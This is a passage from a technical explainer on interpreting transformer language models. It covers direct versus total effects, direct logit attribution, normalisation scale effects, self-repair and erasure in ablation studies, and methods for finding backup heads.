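| Keep $M$'s own contribution, give later components their values from the noised run | Part of the total indirect effect | Indirect effect |

The two meanings of "direct effect" differ even more, because they share no path. If the prompt is the cause, the direct effect is the part of the prompt's effect that bypasses the head, so a large one means that the head accounts for little. If the head is the cause, the direct effect is what the head contributes directly to the answer, so a large one usually means that the head matters. The easiest way to tell which meaning a paper uses is therefore to check whether its definition of the direct effect involves changing the prompt while holding the component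 fixed, or changing the component while holding everything else fixed.

### What a component adds to a logit

The direct effect of a component has a simple formula because the final residual stream is a sum. At END, it is $x_L = x_0 + \sum_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is the output of component $j$ and $m$ is one of these outputs. The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$, and adds a learned bias. Many newer models, and the one McGrath and colleagues studied, use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean or add a bias, and whose $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries.

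Dividing by $\sigma$ is the only nonlinear step, so everything else can go into one fixed vector. Let $w$ be the gain times the difference between the two unembedding vectors, $\gamma \odot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$, with its mean subtracted if the model subtracts means. Then, apart from a constant,

$$Y(a) = \frac{w \cdot x_L}{\sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big( w \cdot x_0 + \sum_j w \cdot c_j \Big)$$

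Now replace $m$ with $m'$ and hold everything else, including $\sigma$, at its value from the ordinary run. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{DE}_M = \frac{w \cdot (x_L - m + m')}{\sigma} - \frac{w \cdot x_L}{\sigma} = \frac{w \cdot (m' - m)}{\sigma}$$

The direct effect is the change in the component's output, divided by the frozen scale and multiplied by the gain and the unembedding. For the logit of a single token, that token's unembedding vector replaces the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors.

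This formula is exact if the "everything else" held fixed includes $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is instead part of the function that turns the stream into logits, it should change along with $m$, and the formula is only an approximation. McGrath and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the direct effect.

### When later components respond

In an actual noising experiment, later components receive a changed stream and change their outputs from $c_j$ to $c_j'$. The final stream is then

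$$x_L' = x_L + (m' - m) + \sum_{j\ \text{later}} (c_j' - c_j)$$

With $\sigma$ still frozen, multiplying by $w$ and dividing by $\sigma$ gives

$$\mathrm{TE}_M = \mathrm{DE}_M + \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \frac{w \cdot (c_j' - c_j)}{\sigma}$$

The component's total effect is its direct effect plus the changes in what later components write directly to the logits. This holds however nonlinear the later components are, because the sum doesn't depend on how they compute $c_j'$. Only the final normalisation scale has to stay fixed, since the effects of changes in earlier scales are already included in the $c_j'$.

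A small example splits up the drop from 3 to 2.6. Suppose that $\sigma = 2$, that $w \cdot m = 2.4$ on the clean prompt, and that $w \cdot m' = 0.4$ for the corrupted activation. The component then contributes 1.2 to the logit difference in the clean run and 0.2 after noising. Two later components respond:

| Part of the final stream | Contribution, clean run | Contribution, $M$ noised | Change |
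|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and all components that $M$ can't affect | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| $M$ | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| A later head | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| A later MLP layer | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The direct effect is −1.0 and the total effect is −0.4. The later components offset 0.6 of the loss, a pattern known as self-repair. Gould and colleagues' method restores $M$ at the end of the noised run, which gives $2.1 + 1.2 + 0.6 - 0.3 = 3.6$ and an indirect effect of +0.6. Poonia and Jain's subtraction gives the same value, $-0.4 - (-1.0) = 0.6$. The formula that uses values from the alternative prompt can give an indirect effect with the opposite sign. If the later head and MLP layer contributed −0.4 and −0.9 on the corrupted prompt, the outcome would be $2.1 + 1.2 - 0.4 - 0.9 = 2$, and the indirect effect would be −1.0.

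The methods of Gould and colleagues and of Poonia and Jain agree exactly only when the scale $\sigma$ is frozen. Otherwise, $M$'s output helps set $\sigma$, so the effect of changing the later components depends on whether $M$ has its old or new output. The two results then differ by an interaction, just as pure and total indirect effects do when the prompt is the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the same accounting for individual heads, with the normalisation running as usual. They add up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attribute the remainder to the final normalisation. This sum shows which later components changed, but not whether they responded to $M$ itself or to a component in between.

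### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is the version of the direct effect in which the replacement is zero, usually with the sign reversed so that a helpful component has a positive score:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_M = \frac{w \cdot m}{\sigma}$$

In the example, $M$ has an attribution of 1.2. The attributions of all components and the embedding add up to the logit difference, apart from the constant. A single ordinary run is enough to compute them all, while patching needs a separate run for every component.

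Papers don't use the term "direct effect" consistently here either. Rushing and Nanda use it for the attribution itself and write $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ for the change under ablation. McGrath and colleagues state that the attribution equals the direct effect of zero ablation, but by their definition the two have opposite signs.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, show how researchers use direct attribution on current models. They looked for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer isn't simply a copy of the words that the head attends to. In their illustration, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes towards "Yuki", the name that answers the question. Attention weights show only where a head reads, so two heads with the same weights may write quite different things. The score instead uses what head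 $h$ writes towards the correct token $y$ from each source position $j$:

$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot \big(\alpha_j\, W_O v_j\big)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector that the head reads at that position, and $W_O$ the matrix that maps it to the residual stream. They add up $\phi_j$ over the passage that contains the answer and subtract the average for an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

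To test the ranking, they ablated the top heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families and measured ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0, while ablating the top 50 from the best earlier method, which relies on attention, lowered it only to 0.292. Part of the improvement came from comparing positions rather than from the attribution. A control that kept the comparison but used attention weights alone lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the top 20 or 50 heads chosen by this control lowered ROUGE-L more than ablating the same number chosen by the attribution score.

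One could object that the experiment is circular, because removing heads that write towards the answer must lower the answer's logit. In reply, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they interpret as heads that support the answer from irrelevant positions, and found little damage. However, a head also gets a negative score if it writes against the answer from the relevant passage, and removing such a head should do no harm, so this control may not fully answer the objection. The model could still do arithmetic and recall memorised facts after they ablated the top heads, which is better evidence that these heads specialise in retrieval.

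### The shared scale

All components share one $\sigma$, so unless $\sigma$ is frozen, changing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this a zero-sum dynamic, in which the normalisation shrinks all contributions when one component writes more and amplifies the remaining ones when an experimenter removes a component.

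Rushing and Nanda derived how much it matters in the simplest case, where no component comes after the ablated head. If the scale goes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta Y = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big) Y + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\, \mathrm{DE}_M$$

The first term rescales the whole existing logit and the second rescales the head's direct effect. If replacing $m$ in the example lowered $\sigma$ from 2 to 1.9, the outcome would change by $0.16 - 1.05 = -0.89$ instead of −1.0, even with all later components held fixed. The first term can matter because existing logits are often much larger than one head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a ratio of only 1.02 changes a gap of 10 logits between two tokens by 0.2.

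Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared DLA with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect. In a copy of the model fine-tuned with a fixed number in place of each $\sigma$, the error was exactly zero, as expected. The large error in the original model may not carry over to logit differences, because part of the rescaling may raise or lower all logits together, and taking a difference would cancel that part.

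Some components, such as confidence neurons in the last MLP layer, work almost entirely through $\sigma$. These neurons have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so with the scale frozen they have almost no direct effect on a logit difference. They change the model's confidence by changing the scale. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. This made the model's predictions worse, but it made no difference in the copy without normalisation.

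Both versions of the calculation are valid. The frozen scale is the right choice for measuring how strongly a component writes towards an answer. The recomputed scale is needed to predict what the model would output without the component.

### Centring and the choice of baseline

Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. A head that raises every logit by 2 therefore has no effect on the probabilities, although its attribution on the correct token alone is 2. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, correct for this by centring the logits, or subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary. A logit difference also removes the common shift, but it only measures the effect on one token relative to another. A head that raises only "Mary" and "John", by 2 each, has a centred attribution of nearly 2 on "Mary" but an attribution of 0 on the difference between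 the two.

The choice of baseline matters just as much, because a baseline of zero gives a component credit for everything it writes, including what it writes on every prompt. In the example, $M$ contributes 1.2 on the clean prompt and 0.2 on the corrupted one, so its attribution is 1.2, but the direct effect of the difference between the prompts has a magnitude of 1.0. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head for which nearly all of the attribution comes from output that is the same on every prompt.

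Janiak and colleagues studied L0H2, a head in the small four-layer model GELU-4L. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors point in the direction that the head usually writes, and built prompts for which these tokens were the right continuation. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Direct logit attribution (DLA) showed that L0H2 contributed considerably to this difference. When they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, the attribution hardly changed, so the head contributes to "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. They repeated the test on the heads with the highest attributions for each prompt, and those attributions changed a great deal.

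A baseline from other prompts would have revealed the problem, because $m' - m$ would have been close to zero in the relevant direction. But it wouldn't have revealed that six of the eight heads in layer 2 read L0H2's output and write roughly the opposite, cancelling on average about 61% of its apparent contribution to the logits. If L0H2's output did vary with the prompt, it could have a large direct effect against any baseline and still matter little to the final answer. Janiak and colleagues chose their four tokens to produce misleading attributions, and they studied one head in one small model, so their result shows that the error can happen but not how common it is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, and combining DLA with activation patching.

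The baseline also affects how much the scale moves. Rushing and Nanda ablated head L11H2 of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Frozen and recomputed scales are therefore most likely to differ under zero ablation, at least for this head.

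### Components with no direct effect

A component's output at any position before the last has a direct effect of exactly zero, because it can reach the prediction only if a later attention head moves it to the last position. A head that reads from earlier positions can still have a direct effect if it writes at the last one. In the IOI circuit, nine of the 26 heads (the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads) write at earlier positions. DLA can't detect their contribution, although the name movers depend on it. DLA is also a poor way to find the S-inhibition heads, which write at the last position but mainly influence where the name movers attend.

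Poonia and Jain's study shows how large this blind spot can be. They told Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student", and selected questions that the model answered correctly with one identity and wrongly with another. They then copied activations from the correct run into the wrong one. To measure a layer's direct effect, they swapped its output only immediately before the final normalisation. The outcome was the change in the correct option's logit minus the average change across the four options, which amounts to centring over those options alone.

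MLP layers 1 to 3 had some of the largest total effects, but only MLP layers near the end of the model had any direct effect. Poonia and Jain concluded that the early layers work purely through later ones. In layer 1, patching only the position of the identity word had nearly the same effect as patching all positions. That word is in the instructions, well before the position of the answer, so the architecture already rules out a direct effect from there. The large total effect is the informative finding, because it shows that later layers use what the early layers write about the identity.

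McGrath and colleagues saw the same pattern in their Chinchilla model, where early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the very last layers had almost only a direct effect. Gema and colleagues found limited agreement between the two kinds of measurement in newer models. The ten heads with the highest attribution scores and the ten with the largest effects under activation patching shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Ablating the top-scoring heads together still destroyed retrieval, so Gema and colleagues advise against treating the list as a ranking of individually important heads.

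### The three effects of a successor head

Gould and colleagues report the total, direct and indirect effects of one attention head, L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, which makes their paper a useful test of how to read such numbers. L12H0 is the model's clearest example of a successor head, which takes an item in an ordered series and promotes the next one, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "3" to "4". To see what the head does in ordinary text, they took 128 passages of 512 tokens from a large text collection and measured how ablating the head changed the model's loss on each next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so the head was helping wherever ablation raised the loss. They sorted these cases by what the head seemed to be doing: naming a successor, completing an acronym, naming some larger item in a series, or copying an earlier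 word.

| Effect and ablation | Successor | Acronym | Larger item | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, resample | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Indirect, resample | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total, resample | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Each row shows how the loss that the head saves through one type of effect, summed over every case where it helps, is divided among kinds of text. For direct effects with resample ablation, 33% of the saving comes from text that calls for a successor. The figure for indirect effects is about 6%. These percentages have different denominators, so they are not the direct and indirect shares of the head's effect on successors, and they need not add up to the figure for the total effect. The rest of the saving in each row comes from text that fits none of the four types.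 This is 35% for the direct effect but more than 70% for the indirect effect under the same ablation.

Gould and colleagues conclude that the head's influence through later components is not very important for naming successors. Successors do account for only a small share of the loss the head saves indirectly, but the appendix doesn't report how large that indirect saving is. If it were five times the direct saving, 6% of it would be nearly as much as 33% of the direct saving. The similarity between the total and direct rows suggests that the indirect saving isn't that large, but confirming this would require the losses themselves.

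The paper also describes the direct effect in two incompatible ways. The main text describes ablating the head and then, at the very end, replacing the ablated output with the original, but the appendix gives this procedure for the indirect effect. The main result, 38% for successors with mean ablation, is close to the 33% that the appendix reports for the direct effect and far from its 6.5% for the indirect effect. The main text's wording is therefore probably a mistake, and the experiment probably measured the direct effect. Even with the actual losses and a frozen scale, the direct and indirect savings would not add up exactly to the total, because the loss, unlike a logit difference, is not a linear function of the logits.

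## Why a component's direct and total effects can disagree: self-repair and erasure

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of every layer of their Chinchilla model. For most prompts and layers, the total effect, meaning the drop in the answer's logit when the layer was ablated, was smaller than the direct effect. The two measures also correlated poorly, except in the late layers. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution to the answer and may also disrupt later components that rely on its output.

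If the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, later components or the final normalisation must have offset part of the loss. Later components can do this by supplying what is missing or by no longer cancelling what was there before.

### Two mechanisms in a toy model

McGrath and colleagues illustrate both mechanisms with a model that has only two parts. A component $x$ copies the input $u$, a later component $f$ reads both, and the outcome is the sum of what the two write:

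$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad x = u$$

An experimenter then sets $x$ to 0. Either of these functions leaves the outcome unchanged:

$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{self-repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $u = 2$, the numbers are as follows:

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ in the intact model | $2 - 2 = 0$ | $2 + 0 = 2$ |
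| $y$ with $x = 0$ and $f$ held at its intact value | $0 - 2 = -2$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| $y$ with $x = 0$ and $f$ recomputed | $0 + 0 = 0$ | $0 + 2 = 2$ |
| Direct effect of removing $x$ | −2 | −2 |
| Total effect of removing $x$ | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have the same direct effect, total effect and change in $f$, which rises by 2. Under erasure, $f$ always cancels $x$, so $x$ makes no difference to the outcome. Under self-repair, $x$ supplies the whole outcome, and $f$ writes nothing until $x$ is missing. Only the contribution of $f$ in the intact model distinguishes the two cases. It is −2 under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

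The abrupt switch in the self-repair function is a simplification. If the experimenter set $x$ to 1, $f$ would still supply the full 2 and the outcome would overshoot to 3. The smooth function $f = u - x$ would keep the outcome at 2 for any $x$. It has the same slope as the erasure function, −1, but is shifted upwards by $u$. A later component can therefore respond in proportion to the damage under either mechanism.

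Real components rarely compensate in full. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds to a logit and a later one subtracts 70% of that amount. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 30% of the direct effect. They call this loss of the subtraction "anti-erasure" and count it as a form of self-repair, as most later papers do. Self-repair in this wider sense covers both columns of the table.

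### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in factual recall. They used all 1,209 prompts of Counterfact, a set of factual statements, and cut each one off before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The outcome was the centred logit of the token that the model rated most likely. For every prompt, they

1. ran the model normally and recorded the direct effect of each attention and MLP layer at the last token;
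2. replaced the output of one layer with its output on another prompt, using 15 such prompts in turn because single replacements gave noisy results;
3. recorded the direct effects of all later layers again.

They then added up the changes, which gives what they call the compensatory effect:

$$\mathrm{CE}_M = \sum_{j\ \text{later}} \big( \mathrm{DE}_j^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_j^{\text{intact}} \big)$$

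In this formula, $\mathrm{DE}_j$ is what layer $j$ itself writes towards the answer.

In one example from "The Hydra Effect", ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20 but hardly changed those of the other attention layers. The paper calls this increase the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many of the late MLP layers lowered the answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This lowering is called erasure, and weakening it raises the logit, just as the Hydra effect does.

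Across all prompts, compensation was most predictable for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect. The slope of the fit, not the variance explained, measures how much of the loss later layers restored, and it was below 1 at every layer after layer 13. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A middle layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would then have a total effect of about 0.6 logits.

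After ablations in early layers, most of the response came from attention layers, but after ablations at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped erasing. The best-known number from the Hydra paper therefore mainly reflects this drop in erasure, not the increased contribution from other attention layers that gave the effect its name.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 has backup heads because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But Chinchilla also self-repairs, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which gives an advantage to networks that can tolerate the break. Nobody had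 tested this conjecture when they wrote.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time, and they used ordinary text from The Pile, a large training corpus, in place of factual prompts. Their models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families and ranged from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Llama-7B. For each head, they replaced the output with its output on unrelated text and measured

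$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where the logit is that of the correct next token. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. This is the head's indirect effect as Poonia and Jain compute it. Unlike the compensatory effect, it includes whatever the final normalisation contributes. A negative value for a helpful head means that the ablation damaged later components too, so that the loss exceeded the direct effect.

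Many heads in the later layers of every model Rushing and Nanda tested showed self-repair. Since most heads contribute little on most tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M showed clear repair on average but almost none on some tokens, and on others, removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Another head, L20H14, had a substantial direct effect that was not clearly related to the loss from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanistic explanation, but they identified two contributors.

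One cause of self-repair is the final normalisation, which usually amplifies what remains after an ablation. In Pythia-1B, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer, yet even these heads showed self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they also describe this figure as a share of the self-repair. They calculated the percentage for each token and capped it between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped ratios were too extreme to average. They point out that the average could also be 30% if normalisation more than restored the direct effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the rest.

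The other contributor is a small number of MLP neurons. When head L30H8 of Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Most of the neurons with the largest responses wrote against the answer in the intact model, so this is again a release of erasure. But it was seldom the same neuron. For one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens.

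These results don't show what share of self-repair MLP neurons account for overall. Rushing and Nanda picked the strongest neuron after seeing the responses, and the strongest of thousands will always look important. About 40% of the neurons in the layer changed by small amounts in both directions and largely cancelled each other out, so the top neurons can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

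### How the share of repair changes with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the compensation into parts that add up exactly. They ablated the heads that retrieve the answer in IOI prompts and sorted everything else into copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and all other heads and MLP layers. With a logit difference as the outcome, the loss at the output is

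$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, $R$ is the suppression that the copy-suppression heads release, $B$ is the net change in all other components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In the terms of the toy model, $R$ is a release of erasure, while $B$ can mix both mechanisms.

When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads of GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. The copy-suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they could restore little more by suppressing less. As the number of ablated heads grew, most of the repair had to come from the other components.

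They then compared Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. At each size, they estimated the effect of ablating heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly above its original value. In the model with 12 billion parameters, the logit difference still fell by 0.38. The larger model had much less suppression to release, about 5% of its clean logit difference compared with 25% in the smaller one, and its other attention heads responded less. The OPT family showed the same trend.

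The 12-billion-parameter model thus restored about a quarter of the loss, while the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70%. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in too many ways. The first removed selected heads and measured a logit difference on IOI prompts, while the Chinchilla experiment removed whole layers and measured a single logit on factual prompts. But there is evidently no fixed rate of repair for converting a total effect into a direct one.

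### Finding the components that compensate

If a backup component does little in the intact model, ablating it alone will not reveal it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July, therefore ablate each candidate twice: once in the intact model, and once after removing a set of primary components that the researcher has chosen. A backup should matter much more the second time. If $P$ is the primary set, $h$ is a candidate head and $z_A$ stands for the logits after ablating a set $A$ ($z_\varnothing$ when nothing is missing), the score is

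$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_P - z_{P \cup \{h\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{h\}}\big)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. For a change $v$ with an entry $v_i$ for each vocabulary item, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes changes that shift all logits equally. The score doesn't refer to the right answer, so it needs no labels.

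Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. They measured how well it ranked the eight backup name movers identified by Wang and colleagues above the other 133 heads, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, and ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their earlier effect, scored 0.758. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage the removal does.

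The ranking is less impressive at the top, where only four of the first eight heads were among the eight documented backups. The other four may include backups that Wang and colleagues missed, since their threshold was arbitrary. A simpler score, the change in a head's direct effect after the removal, reached an AUC of 0.971, but the comparison unfairly favours it because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads in much the same way.

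The experiment also shows where the compensation came from. The table gives the direct contributions to the logit difference before and after zero ablation of the name movers. The last row of contributions is the remainder.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
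| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

In the best-studied case of self-repair, the name movers directly contributed almost the whole logit difference, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. The backup heads nearly tripled their contribution, gaining about 1.1 logits, but this was only about half of the compensation. The remaining heads gained slightly more. In the intact model, their net contribution had been against the answer. Gong and colleagues don't break this group down, but it includes the negative name movers, so some of its gain presumably came from those heads suppressing the answer less.

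To check that the backups' response really matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. They also compared the effects of removing heads separately and together:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single-head effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
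| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone lowers the original 2.57 logits by about 0.3, because the other group is still there. Removing both lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects. About half of the original value remains, so the model must have other routes to the answer besides these eleven heads.

Outside IOI, the evidence for the method is weaker, because no other circuit has documented backups. In tests with four primary sets and three prompt forms each, the score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. When the main induction heads were removed in eight other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, also removing the heads the method selected did more damage than also removing random heads. A gradient-based alternative did about as well on average. The method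 also requires the researcher to name the primary set.

### Does the ablation itself cause the repair?

An ablated run may combine activations that no input would produce, so the model has not been trained to handle such combinations. Rushing and Nanda warn that many instances of self-repair could be uninteresting consequences of this. The part due to normalisation turned out to be a side effect of how ablation changes the length of a vector, although they had originally assumed that models repair themselves intentionally. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes this length most, or freezing the normalisation during the ablation.

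With these precautions, some repair disappears but much remains. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation throughout GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their scores. Other heads' scores fell, and the AUC rose to 0.983. Gupta and colleagues found compensation without removing anything. They rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. They deliberately calibrated the rounding badly, which caused more damage than a careful user would, but this kind of damage does occur in models in use.

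A more radical answer is that nothing reacts to the ablation at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components already push against the ablated one in the intact model, and that ablation merely reveals this. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then jump. A component that always opposes the signal should change in a straight line:

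$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here, $E_r$ is the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict, and $\lambda$ runs from 1 (the neuron's normal value) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement). The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative if the unit counteracts the neuron.

Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the equation, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' data also show a nearly linear response. When they reduced the name movers' output to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal size, the backup heads' output grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%.

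This is good evidence against a switch, but it doesn't show that all self-repair is erasure. In the toy model, $-x$ and $u - x$ have the same slope, but only the first writes against the answer in the intact model. The eight backup heads of GPT-2 small together write in favour of the answer before anything is removed and more strongly afterwards, so they cannot simply be ceasing to oppose it. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task besides IOI, and they chose units whose output weights relate to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere. In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, perhaps because replacing an activation with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing it does.

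Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that models have such components because each layer reduces the error remaining in the prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads may then be able to make the same correction, and once the earliest has made it, the rest have nothing left to correct. They support this by reporting that backup heads start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, at least from informal observation, which counts against the explanation.

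### Contribution or loss: what importance means

A component can therefore be important because it contributes to the answer in the intact model or because the model does worse without it. The name movers of GPT-2 small contribute 2.52 logits to the answer, but removing them makes the model only 0.28 logits worse.

The argument for using contribution is that researchers who ask how a model produced an answer want to know about a run in which nothing was missing. In the toy model of self-repair, $x$ supplies the whole outcome in that run, even though $f$ would have replaced it if $x$ had been missing. McGrath and colleagues caution that when an automated search ranks components by total effect, its measure does not fully reflect how the intact network computes.

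The first reason to judge importance by loss is erasure. If a later component always cancels what $x$ writes, $x$ has a direct effect of 2 but no influence on the outcome, so it would be a mistake to call it important. Janiak and colleagues' head L0H2 is close to this case, because later heads cancel most of its output. Loss is also the relevant measure for anyone who plans to change the model, for example by pruning heads to save computation.

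The total effect understates the contribution of a component that has a backup, and the direct effect overstates the contribution of one whose output later components erase. When the two effects disagree, the researcher can tell these cases apart by checking what the compensating components write in the intact model. Backups write nothing there, while erasing components write against the answer. In IOI, both mechanisms operate at once. McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the answer, the one that acts in the intact network or those that would compensate for it, and suggest looking to theories of actual causation, in which causes with a backup are a standard problem.

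Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about the practical consequences of self-repair. A circuit search only has to identify which components belong to the circuit, and a few matter so much more than the rest that they should stand out even after partial repair. This argument works for a component whose effect shrinks by half, but not for the backup heads. The separate effects of the eight backups add up to 0.37 logits, an average of less than 0.05 each, so a search that tests one head at a time could easily discard them all. Gong and colleagues warn that when the aim is to remove a behaviour, an analysis of the intact model may appear to have located all of it even though the model can still produce it by another route.

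## Interaction: why the effects of components do not add up

Removing the name movers and backup heads of GPT-2 small together does nearly twice as much damage as their separate effects predict. Even a single component's effect on the output depends on the state of the rest of the model. The interaction term INT (TIE minus PIE) measures this dependence, and was −1.6 in the four-run example. Vaidvanathan and colleagues traced the term to the transformer architecture and measured it in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

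### A route around every component

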